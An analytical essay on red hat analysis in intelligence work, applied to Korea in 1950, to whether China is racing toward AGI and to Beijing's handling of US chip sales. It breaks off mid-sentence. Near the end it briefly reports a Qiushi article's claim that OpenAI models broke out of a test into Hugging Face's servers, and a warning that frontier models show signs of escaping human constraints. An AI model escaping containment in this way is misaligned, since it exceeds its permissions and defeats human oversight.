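# Red hat analysis and the modelling of Chinese decisions on AI

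## What red hat analysis is and how it is done

Red hat analysis is a technique from US intelligence work for forecasting what a foreign leader or group will do. The analyst reasons from the leader's position, culture and information, as if the decision were the analyst's to make. Red is the enemy's colour in American war games, so putting on the red hat means thinking as the enemy. The method is one of the structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures that put an analyst's reasoning in a form others can check. Researchers at think tanks reason in much the same way when they predict what Beijing will do about artificial intelligence, though most never use the name.

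Red hat analysis is meant to prevent mirror imaging, the assumption that a foreign actor has the same motives, values or understanding of an issue as the analyst. Few people would openly defend this assumption, but analysts tend to make it when they call an actor irrational. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (Sheen, 2021) quotes a warning about this from Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote on the psychology of analysis. Heuer argued that when foreign leaders seem to act irrationally or against their own interest, the analyst has often projected American values onto them and missed the logic they were following.

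The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner used the phrase differently in 1961, when he wrote of a "mirror image" in US–Soviet relations, meaning that each side held the same distorted, hostile picture of the other. Some writers on China also use it this way. Abbe (2026) does so in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph, when observing that Washington and Beijing each describe the other as expansionist. Mirror imaging in the intelligence analyst's sense can make an adversary look too cautious just as easily as hostile.

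### Korea, October 1950

That happened in the autumn of 1950, when American-led UN forces had broken the North Korean army and were driving it back towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the press that Chinese intervention would be "sheer madness". On 12 October the CIA concluded that full-scale intervention was "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviets had decided on global war (Rose, 2001, *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*). Three days later General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, assured President Truman that China would stay out. By 19 October, according to Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu*, 260,000 Chinese soldiers had crossed the river.

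Acheson's two words are a pure example of mirror imaging. China had just come out of a long civil war, its economy was weak, and the United States had nuclear weapons, so Washington thought it would be irrational for China to enter the war. Corrado (2023), in *Biases blind us to the risk of Chinese military intervention in Korea*, points out that what looks like "certain suicide" to one country can look like an acceptable risk to another. Mao Zedong had other considerations. He had told the Politburo on 4 August that an American victory in Korea would threaten China, and Truman had already sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, which blocked Mao's planned invasion of Taiwan.

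China experts had a mixed record in the Korean War. The essay *Victory Disease and Intelligence Failure in the Korean War (1950-53)* cites an Army historian's finding that many military observers expected Chinese troops to be badly equipped and led. Some of those observers had helped train Chinese soldiers to fight Japan. But Edmund Clubb of the State Department used Chinese propaganda and his knowledge of Communist ideology to judge, by mid-October, that a large Chinese intervention was likely. Rose adds that the political row over who had "lost" China had silenced American scholars who might have told the government that Beijing would never let Moscow run its affairs.

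Washington was partly modelling the wrong man, because CIA analysts assumed that Moscow decided for every communist state. They read Moscow rather well. Stalin did fear a war with the United States, and around 8 October he asked Mao not to launch a large offensive against American troops. Five days later, the Chinese Politburo decided to enter the war even without Soviet support. Analysts who did a careful red hat exercise on Stalin would have understood him but failed to predict China's decision.

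### Red hat and red team

The March 2009 edition of the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook of structured techniques, describes the method on pages 31 to 33 as "Red Team Analysis". Heuer and Randolph Pherson call it "Red Hat Analysis" in the textbook from which Sheen took the notes. The CIA text is older than the 2009 edition, since a 2008 handbook also titled *A Tradecraft Primer*, from the DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, presents itself as a companion to it.

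The two accounts differ mainly on who does the work. The CIA had in mind a separate team of experts who could think like the adversary. Heuer and Pherson drop that requirement and let any analyst who needs to forecast foreign behaviour do or organise a red hat analysis, provided the analyst has the cultural expertise or can get it. Some writers treat red team and red hat analysis as one technique, as Çencen and Kocamanoğlu (2024) do in the title of *A Glance the Importance of Red Team (Hat) Analysis*.

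"Red hat" is the more practical term because "red team" now mostly means something else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems, and WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026) reports that the practice has spread from computer security to AI safety. Army red teams have often worked on their own side's plans. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Team Handbook* describes a "pre-mortem", in which members spend up to half an hour imagining that a plan has failed disastrously and listing the reasons.

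These jobs overlap with red hat analysis, since a hacker hired to break into a bank also has to think like a thief. But the hacker succeeds by finding any weakness, and it hardly matters whether a real thief would have picked that weakness or that bank. The red hat analyst is trying to work out what the thief would pick.

### The procedure

Sheen copies out Heuer and Pherson's short procedure. Korea in early October 1950 can illustrate what each step might have involved, though hindsight makes the steps look easier than they would have been.

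The organiser first gathers people who know the target, the conditions it operates in, and the personality, motives and thinking style of the senior decision-maker. If possible, some of them should know the adversary's culture from the inside, because they speak the language, share the ethnic background or have lived in the region for a long time. For Korea, that would have meant Clubb and the silenced scholars, along with people who had read Mao's 1938 treatise *On Protracted War*, which set out the fast, dispersed style of fighting that later surprised MacArthur's command. Someone would also have had to insist at this stage that the decision-maker to model was in Beijing.

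Next the organiser presents a stimulus, a situation or event that participants must respond to. The more specific it is, the better the exercise is likely to go. Participants could answer "What does China want in Korea?" with an essay, but if they are told "American troops are about to cross the 38th parallel and the Politburo meets tonight", they have to decide what to do.

The participants then answer as the leader, in the first person. Heuer and Pherson suggest questions such as "What are my supporters expecting from me?" and "How will the United States respond?" They also have the leader ask whether the decision has to be made now and what the consequences of a wrong one would be. These simple questions lead participants to consider things that an outside analyst may never think about. For example, if Mao had asked whether the decision could wait, he would have had to consider an American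 army permanently stationed on the Yalu.

The analyst then writes up the results. Besides an ordinary report, Heuer and Pherson suggest writing an imagined conversation in which the leader and the other players discuss the issue, or drafting a document that the adversary would itself produce, such as a set of orders, a directive or a policy paper. For Korea, such a draft can be compared with a real document, Mao's cable to Stalin of 2 October, which said that China would intervene and asked for Soviet military help. An analyst who tried to draft that cable in advance would have had to write down what China lacked, why it should intervene anyway, and what it would do if Stalin refused, all of which a page about "Chinese intentions" could leave out.

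Finally, the group's report lists the alternatives it considered and explains why it chose one as the most likely. Without this step, the exercise is only role-play that nobody can check. Mao could have continued covert aid, held a defensive line at the border, waited for Soviet air cover, or sent in the army. American intelligence judged covert aid the most likely. If a report had set out the four options side by side with reasons, a sceptic like Clubb could have pointed to the exact step where the argument went wrong.

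### The wrong question

Heuer and Pherson stress that the organiser must not ask "What would you do if you were in their shoes?", although most people would naturally explain the technique that way. The question puts analysts in the leader's position but lets them keep their own way of thinking. An American official imagining himself in Mao's position in October 1950 would have kept his own sense of what a sane government risks, and would have stayed out of the war. The exercise would then have produced the same answer as Acheson's, and analysts would have been more confident in it because it seemed to come from the Chinese side.

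The right question is how "this person or group in that particular culture and circumstance" would most likely think, behave and respond. It is much harder to answer because it requires facts about someone else, such as what a leader believes about American intentions, which past defeats he brings up in meetings, and what he has got wrong. Heuer held that an analyst has to understand even the misperceptions of foreign leaders, and a leader's mistakes are what an analyst is least likely to discover by putting himself in the leader's shoes.

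The sample that accompanies the CIA's account of the method inadvertently illustrates the difficulty of adopting a foreign perspective. It is an excerpt on Iran by an Iranian scholar. The excerpt usefully gives readers a native view, but no American analyst role-played to produce it, so it doesn't show that an analyst can. If anything, it suggests a simpler approach, which is to read what people in the country write. That approach is also limited, because what a scholar publishes may differ from how a leader reasons in private.

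### What the method cannot do

The CIA concedes in the Primer that analysts never fully escape their own mindset. According to Sheen's notes, Heuer and Pherson write that people who don't know the foreign culture and situation well see their own view of a problem as the only reasonable one, so the technique is of limited value without a real understanding of the other country. This limitation is serious because the method works best for people who already know the adversary and are least prone to mirror imaging. A group of generalists can follow every step faithfully and still describe how they themselves would think.

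Psychologists call the general skill of seeing a situation as someone else does "perspective taking", and their results on whether it helps in negotiation are mixed. Abbe also reports that when people already feel threatened, taking an adversary's perspective can deepen their suspicion. Abbe's remedy is what the monograph calls "perspective seeking", which means looking for evidence of what the other side thinks and revising one's view when the evidence contradicts it. Most of the work in a red hat analysis should therefore happen before anyone tries to reason as the adversary.

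Little is known about how often red hat forecasts come true. RAND found that US intelligence agencies strongly promoted structured techniques but had made little effort to check whether the techniques improved analysis. The closest experimental evidence is discouraging. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) found that people who imagined themselves in others' roles predicted decisions barely better than chance.

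Heuer and Pherson also write, in the passage that Sheen reproduces, that the method is most likely to succeed with a specific person who has the authority to decide, which makes authoritarian leaders and small cohesive groups such as terrorist cells the obvious candidates. It is considerably less likely to succeed where a legislature constrains the decision or conflicting interest groups influence it. When a finance ministry, an army and a dozen provinces bargain over a decision, the result is no single person's view, so the analyst has no single person's perspective to adopt. Mao's Politburo in 1950 was close to the ideal case. Chinese AI policy fits less obviously, because it involves ministries, local governments and companies as well as a dominant leader.

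The same textbook offers another tool for decisions that come out of bargaining, a simplified version of a forecasting model by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. The analyst arranges the possible policies along a line from 0 to 100 and places each faction at the policy it favours. The strongest faction gets a strength of 100 and the others get proportionately less. In the 1980s CIA analysts fed such estimates into software that looked for the policy that could beat every other one head-to-head. A test from those years, which Sheen's notes also report, found that traditional analysis and the software were each broadly right in about nine cases out of ten, but that the software's forecasts were exactly right twice as often. Unlike red hat analysis, this method doesn't require the analyst to imagine being the decision-maker. An analyst therefore has to find out whether one man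 or twenty offices will make a decision before choosing between the two methods.

### The attribution error

An analyst who works hard to avoid mirror imaging can make the opposite mistake, the attribution error, which is to explain what others do by their character and underrate the pressures of their situation. We tend to explain our own conduct almost entirely by our circumstances. Heuer and Pherson warn that analysts are especially prone to the attribution error when they assume that an adversary means harm and they know little about the pressures on it.

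MacArthur's headquarters made both mistakes within a few weeks. Until November 1950 it insisted that China would not fight in force, assuming the Chinese were too sensible to do so. Once Chinese troops had plainly arrived, MacArthur attributed the intervention to China's character, describing the country as a new imperialist power with a "lust for expansion", according to *Victory Disease and Intelligence Failure in the Korean War (1950-53)*. Neither explanation took much account of the American army approaching China's border, which Beijing had been warning about through Indian diplomats.

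American analysts may be particularly prone to this. Abbe reviews experiments in which observers had to predict whether a person who had been helpful before would help again, even if it meant missing another commitment. Koreans weighed both the person's record and the situation, while Americans tended to disregard the situation. Americans also assumed that a speaker paid to argue for a position believed in it. These studies tested ordinary people judging individuals, so they are weak evidence of how an intelligence officer would judge a Politburo. Psychologists also dispute whether the tendency is always an error, since people's behaviour often does reveal their preferences in a society where they are fairly free to choose. One recent comparison of Americans and Chinese on 12 cognitive tasks found very few differences.

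In this procedure, guarding against one of the two errors makes the other easier to commit. Speaking as "I" helps with attribution, because people readily notice the pressures on themselves, and a participant who has to answer to Mao's supporters will soon start talking about constraints. But it also lets participants bring in their own values. Insisting on the foreign culture keeps those values out, but makes it easy to replace the leader with a stock figure who acts as he does because he is Chinese, or a Communist.

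## Is Beijing racing to build AGI?

In 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, hosted an event on US–China competition in AI. An audience member asked why the technology hadn't already done more to destabilise relations between the two countries. Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University said that if he were Xi Jinping and had listened to what the leading American labs say about AI transforming the economy, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". The panel left the question largely unanswered.

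Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, answered it a week later from the official summary of a Politburo session on AI that Xi had chaired that April. Chinese state television's headline called for self-reliance and an "application-oriented" approach, and in the summary Xi talked about industry, data and training people. Rinehart concluded that Chinese leaders want to put AI to work throughout the economy as fast as possible and care much less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. On this account, Xi can tolerate the American lead because he isn't racing to build AGI.

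Krejsa had asked the question that Heuer and Pherson tell organisers not to ask, which introduced an American belief into the analysis. Many people at the leading US labs expect AI to become good enough at coding and research to build its own successor, which would then build a better one. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), calls this the labs' dominant theory of how AGI will arrive. Anyone who holds this theory will think a lead of a few months matters enormously, because the lead would keep growing.

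Xi would find the lead intolerable only if he had heard these claims, believed them, and expected the gap to widen. There are reasons to expect it to narrow instead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, once estimated at 12 to 14 months, has shrunk to two or three. A leader who looked at those figures might be quite patient.

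Still, unlike many forecasters, Krejsa noticed that the real Xi was not behaving like the imagined one. Either Xi lacked one of those beliefs, or he held them all and was responding in ways outsiders couldn't see. Analysts of Chinese AI have been arguing about which explanation is right ever since.

### The case for a race

Matthew Johnson made a detailed case in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025). He starts with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, whose research targets included theory and models of 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), the usual Chinese term for AGI. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to venture into the uncharted zones of AI. The city of Beijing backed a new AGI institute in 2020 and promised in 2023 to explore new paths towards AGI. Anhui province wrote a three-year plan, and Shanghai listed AGI subfields in April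 2025. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for putting AI into every part of the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Other analysts read AI+ as proof that China prefers applications to AGI. Johnson thinks the Party wants both, because deployment brings it growth and legitimacy, while frontier research brings it control over the technology.

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) also see a race, but they think China may be taking a different route to AGI. Their report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Wuhan's AI Development*, describes how a state research institute, Huawei and a group from Peking University are putting AI into the city's factories and services. They are also building a "social simulator", a virtual society that one developer says contains millions of people. The developers expect AI to become more general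 by acting in the real world and learning from the results, an approach known as embodiment. A separate CSET reply to the applications-first view adds that China is investing in several routes at once, including brain-inspired AI and the large models that American labs favour.

### The case for diffusion

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, but want a general-purpose technology that will speed up manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and government services. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Both the policymakers' goals and the developers' priorities suit a country with few advanced chips and many factories.

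In 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published a dialogue on this question between a Believer and a Skeptic, and sided with the Skeptic, especially on government policy. Its anonymous writer found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon and no central AGI project, and noted that Chinese labs had a small fraction of their American rivals' money. The writer also partly blamed the question itself, because it "assumes a monolith where none exists".

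The diffusion camp can explain how Xi and an American official might draw different conclusions from the same news. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans fit every new result into a story about whether AGI is close, while Chinese leaders judge the evidence without treating AGI as the endpoint. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential Chinese view treats AI much like electricity. A country can electrify late and still catch up, and there is no final winner. If Xi thinks of AI this way, that mostly resolves Krejsa's puzzle.

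### A meeting and a word

Johnson and Rinehart both rely on the April 2025 Politburo session. Rinehart quotes the passages about industry, and Johnson quotes Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Both quotations are in the official summary, and neither mentions AGI. In Johnson's view, the phrase "new generation AI" has included generalisable intelligence since 2017, so Xi was tacitly endorsing AGI. By that reasoning, almost any Party statement about AI endorses AGI, so the April statement is poor evidence that anything had changed.

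Rinehart makes a simpler mistake by treating these summaries as evidence of what worries Xi. The Party publishes them because it wants people to read them, and they needn't reveal his concerns. The choice of lecturer may be more informative. Qian reports that Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo that day. Zheng is a professor who expects AGI to sense, act in and adjust to its physical and social surroundings, but nobody outside the meeting knows how much of this he told the Politburo.

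The term 通用人工智能 can mean AGI in the Silicon Valley sense or merely AI that handles more than one kind of task. When the Politburo first used it, in spring 2023, the whole industry was talking about human-level AI, and ChinaTalk's Believer finds it hard to imagine that the leaders weren't. The Skeptic replies that Chinese state media usually clarify such announcements, and that a *People's Daily* article soon explained the term as the opposite of specialised AI. The industry ministry then made it a funding category alongside the Metaverse, with projects that aimed for data centres of just 1,024 graphics chips. Neither translation works in every case, since "AGI" can make ordinary industrial policy look like a race and "general-purpose AI" would hide any real ambition.

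The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 cleared up some of this. In the English version that Qian quotes, researchers are to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence promotes 通用大模型, or general-purpose large models. Qian argues that the planners wouldn't have listed the two separately if they meant the same thing, so sceptics can no longer dismiss the term as a name for chatbots. The distinction also weakens Johnson's case. Johnson had cited a ministry meeting of June 2025 as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, but that meeting was about general large models.

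Even in its stronger sense, 通用人工智能 may fall short of what American labs have in mind. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"; Peng and Zeng 2026), a *People's Daily* commentator tells an AI scientist that people talk about 通用人工智能 with great enthusiasm, then raises superintelligence as a separate topic.

As with Mao's cable, an analyst can compare the Five-Year Plan with an imagined draft, in this case one by Krejsa's Xi, which would surely put AGI near the top. The actual plan mentions AGI in part of one sentence, using the verb "explore", and leaves it out of the executive summary. Its strongest language is about semiconductors, for which Chan notes that it calls for "extraordinary measures". The dates count against reading this as the first step of a leader desperate for AGI, because China set its big semiconductor goals in 2014 and sped up after two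 rounds of American restrictions. The second round began in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

### Money, chips and founders

The spending figures suggest that Beijing is not racing to build AGI, but they don't settle the question. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of about $160 billion each, or nine times Alibaba's yearly rate. The Bank of China promised a trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, but that money also has to cover robots, new materials and biomanufacturing.

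Chinese firms are short of both capital and advanced chips, so low spending doesn't prove low ambition. ChinaTalk's Skeptic makes a better argument, based on how China used the chips it already had. By one estimate the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but their owners spread them across small sites and left many underused. If people in China expected AGI soon, the Skeptic argues, somebody would have combined the chips into large clusters.

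This argument is mirror imaging, though it comes from the side that usually criticizes mirror imaging. It assumes that anyone who believes in AGI will want an enormous cluster, because believers in California do. It also assumes that "somebody" has the power to collect chips from many different owners, although ChinaTalk itself had warned against treating China as a monolith.

A Chinese scientist who sees embodiment as a route to AGI would spend money on robots. Local governments have paid for training centres where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks and collect data. Chan counts such centres as diffusion, while CSET's researchers would count them as a route to AGI. Qian suspects that the state wants robots because the workforce is shrinking, and that some of the scientists who build them want to build AGI.

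CSET's researchers avoid the Skeptic's mistake because they take seriously a path that American labs mostly ignore. But they rely too heavily on what Chinese developers say about their own projects. A professor who tells a forum that a city simulator will lead to general intelligence may believe it, but also needs funding and so has an incentive to say it.

Company founders have talked about AGI much more bluntly than officials. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calls superintelligence the ultimate goal. Liang again appears committed to AGI in a leaked transcript of a closed meeting with investors in May 2026, which Thompson cites. Private remarks are better evidence than a press release, even if Liang also had reason to impress investors. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese firms take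 AGI more seriously than most observers think, and he seems to be right about the firms. But the firms' views are weak evidence of Xi's. Even after Liang met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, the government's annual work report promoted AI+, the wide use of large models, and AI-enabled phones.

Defence work is harder to judge. Hannas and colleagues say that Wuhan's supercomputing centre serves national defence among other fields, and that the United States has no reliable system for tracking Chinese progress in AI. The lack of a visible crash programme is therefore only modest evidence that none exists, though poor visibility isn't evidence of a race either. A secret project on the American scale would take a large share of China's scarce advanced chips, and Chinese companies would notice the shortage. A smaller project using other methods could stay hidden much more easily.

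### Who decides

Xi picks the topics of the Politburo's study sessions and sets the overall direction. Below him, the State Council issues national plans such as AI+, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads a new Central Science and Technology Commission. The industry ministry funds projects, while the Cyberspace Administration licenses chatbots and writes the rules for them. Provinces run their own schemes, state banks provide loans, and private companies build most of the leading models.

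These bodies don't always work towards the same goal. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot ready in March 2023, then waited months for the Cyberspace Administration to finish its rules and let the public use it. Ideas also pass from scientists up to policymakers. Qian describes state-backed labs that justify AGI research as a contribution to AI+, and finds that the Five-Year Plan's list of technologies closely follows what leading scientists had already been saying about the path to AGI. So AGI may appear in a national plan because Xi wants it, or because scientists lobbied for it successfully.

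It helps to split the question in two, because red hat analysis works best on one person with the authority to decide. Only the top leadership could order a crash programme, so an analyst can sensibly role-play Xi for that decision, provided the scenario is specific, such as an American lab announcing that its AI now does its own research and the Politburo meeting that night. How much AGI research China does in an ordinary year depends on bargaining among ministries, provinces, labs and firms. Role-playing Xi is of little use for that second question, and the faction model described earlier fits better.

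Johnson is the most exposed to this problem, treating city subsidies, a competition in Inner Mongolia and a speech by Alibaba's chief executive as parts of one state-directed project. Chan does better by separating policymakers from companies, but "Chinese policymakers" is still a large group to credit with a single goal.

### What changed in 2026

ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it would change its view if the government or major investors began "radically centralizing resources" and the tone of public statements changed. The tone has changed. In his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi spoke of "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, calls this Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor, notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of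 their remarks, and that Xi now gave it a prominent place.

But Xi also repeated China's commitment to open-source AI, which would be an odd policy if he thought a few months' lead would decide everything. Kendra Schaefer, also writing for DigiChina, sees a chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. That is still a competitive aim, but Beijing would be competing for users.

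In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes considers four readings of China's approach and concludes that it is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. Stokes writes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and might never do so. This description is probably fair, but it is hard to use as a forecast because a mix of four readings would fit almost anything China did next.

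The most surprising document appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The warning was deliberate, since the journal's website ran the passage again eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (是说新语, 2026).

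The essay's timing and content are reasons not to take it entirely at face value. *Qiushi* published it three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, where, by Trump's account, the two agreed on joint guardrails for AI. The warning is one sentence in a long text that also attacks American export controls without naming the United States. The remedies are also mild. Qing Yuan doesn't ask anyone to slow down, and proposes that countries start by cooperating on subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

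Even so, the essay weakens the idea that Chinese leaders see AI only as a tool for factories. ChinaTalk's Believer argued that nobody worries about extinction from a technology they don't think can transform the world. Party writers also clearly follow the American debate. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on *Qiushi*'s website in July, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) described how OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. The article cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that humans lose control of AI, and Elon Musk's warning about what might follow once AGI exists.

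Krejsa imagined that Xi had heard what the American labs were saying and couldn't bear to be behind. Zhong Yan had heard it too, and concluded that the Americans were careless and that the world needed better rules. Zhong Yan made this argument in public, and Xi may reason differently in private, but few Americans who put themselves in Xi's place would have thought of it.

The other half of ChinaTalk's test has not been met. China is concentrating money and effort on semiconductors, in a push that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, and embodied AI is a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. Nobody has produced public evidence of a comparable national project for AGI. As of December 2026, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the state supports research towards it but has not made it the main goal.

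The test itself may be too American, however. A search of Chinese documents for 通用人工智能 (AGI) would miss the *Qiushi* essay, which warns of an intelligence explosion without using the term. Companies can be just as easy to miss. Qian reports that MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. A state-backed lab in Shanghai claimed that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The lab presented this work as a contribution to AI+, whereas an American lab would probably have called it the beginning of recursive self-improvement.

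## How would Beijing answer an offer of American chips?

China's purchases of American chips can be checked from outside Beijing, unlike Xi's views on AGI. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, reports its sales every quarter. In 2025 Washington twice relaxed its export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. The first time, American officials explained on television what they expected to gain.

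### Two offers

The first offer was the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had announced for the Chinese market in late 2023, after Washington banned the stronger H100 and H200. In mid-April 2025 Washington stopped H20 sales too, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to resume H20 sales in China*. On 14 July Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to license the sales again, and Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also discussed the news on Chinese state television.

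Beijing then began discouraging purchases. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, were looking for ways to move companies off the H20. State media called the chip unsafe and outdated. Companies held off buying and cut their orders. This was awkward for Nvidia, which had ordered more H20s from its manufacturer after seeing high demand.

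In December 2025 President Trump offered a much better chip, the H200, the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024. Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US Treasury received 25 per cent of each sale. Over the next six months the Commerce Department approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent was approved for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000.

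Hardly any of these chips arrived at first. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that every purchase also needed the NDRC's approval, and that Huang told investors Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. In May 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had yet to earn any revenue from the H200 in China and didn't know whether Beijing would let any of the chips in.

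Beijing relaxed its position slightly that summer. On 8 July the news site The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy some H200s if they said how many they needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000 (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). Six days later Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

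By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Washington would have let each buy up to 100,000, but Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that Beijing wanted companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland, to help Chinese chipmakers. Regulators suggested Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough data centres to house large numbers of H200s.

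In the end Nvidia stopped the sales itself. On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that the company would ship China no more licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) ("Nvidia stops selling H200 chips to China; third-quarter results beat expectations") puts sales of these chips to China in the quarter just ended at $2.4 billion. If that revenue had come only from the 20,000 chips delivered by August, each would have cost $120,000, so Nvidia had probably shipped many more by the end of the quarter. Even so, China accounted for only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue.

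### What American officials expected

On 15 July 2025, the day after Nvidia's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 decision on CNBC. He said America was selling China only its "fourth best" chip and wanted to sell enough of them that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in Rabello (2025), *Lutnick*). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told the same channel that the H20 was a "deprecated chip" and that America needed to take market share from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival (summarised in Lowe (2025), *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

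The officials said what they wanted but gave no dates or quantities, so their statements are hard to score strictly. But the policy made sense only if the Chinese bought the chips. Nvidia was counting on that too when it ordered more H20s.

The forecast was broadly right about Chinese companies, but wrong about the Chinese state for almost a year. The companies had liked the H20 before the April ban, and in 2026 Chinese AI labs were struggling to find enough computing power. Exporters applied for licences to send 3.4 million chips to China, though that figure is what sellers hoped to ship and may exaggerate what buyers wanted.

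Lutnick argued that Chinese developers relied on American technology and would therefore keep buying it as long as American chips stayed a step ahead of Chinese ones. He was right about the reliance, since Nvidia's software is a large part of why Chinese companies hesitate to switch. But he assumed that the developers would decide whether to buy the chips. The Chinese government could overrule them, and their dependence on American technology gave it a reason to do so.

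Events in July 2026 fit Lutnick's theory better. *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) quotes Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, who thought Beijing might allow imports because Chinese chips were unlikely to close the gap in computing power soon. So Beijing did buy because it needed to, but far less than Washington had approved, and companies had to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. Sacks's hope of winning customers from Huawei was largely unfulfilled.

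An analyst could have started from Lutnick's own interview and forecast the opposite, that Beijing would refuse the chips to protect its own chipmakers. Quartz quotes him saying that China was "more than capable of building their own". That forecast would have been wrong about the companies offered the chips, which never wanted to refuse them, but right about the state from the summer of 2025 until July 2026. After that, a forecast of flat refusal would have been wrong about the state too.

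The events of November 2026 do not confirm any forecast about Beijing. Huang had resigned, Nvidia was under political pressure over alleged sales of restricted chips, and Caixin describes the new management as markedly more cautious about China. If Chinese companies buy no H200s in 2027, that will be weak evidence about whether Beijing would have let them.

### A red hat exercise for 15 July 2025

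The reconstruction below was made with hindsight but uses only facts that were public on 15 July 2025, the day Lutnick and Sacks explained the H20 decision. It has three roles because Beijing's response involved companies and ministries as well as Xi.

The stimulus is that day's news that Washington will let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, three months after banning the sales. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, has called the H20 America's fourth-best chip and said that he wants Chinese developers addicted to American technology. He has also linked the sales to a deal on rare earth magnets, according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025). Sacks has said that the sales are aimed at Huawei. Chinese companies like the chip, but the Politburo's April session on AI stressed self-reliance.

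**The top leader.** *What are my supporters expecting from me?* I have told the Party that China must rely on itself, and an American minister has just said on television that he means to get our developers addicted. Every official here learned about the Opium Wars at school, so I can't look grateful. *Does this have to be decided now?* No. The Americans want to sell, and I can say yes later. *What if I am wrong?* If I turn the chips away and Huawei can't make enough, our labs lose time. If everyone buys them and Washington cuts us off again, Huawei will have lost the customers it needed in order to improve. The leader's instruction might read:

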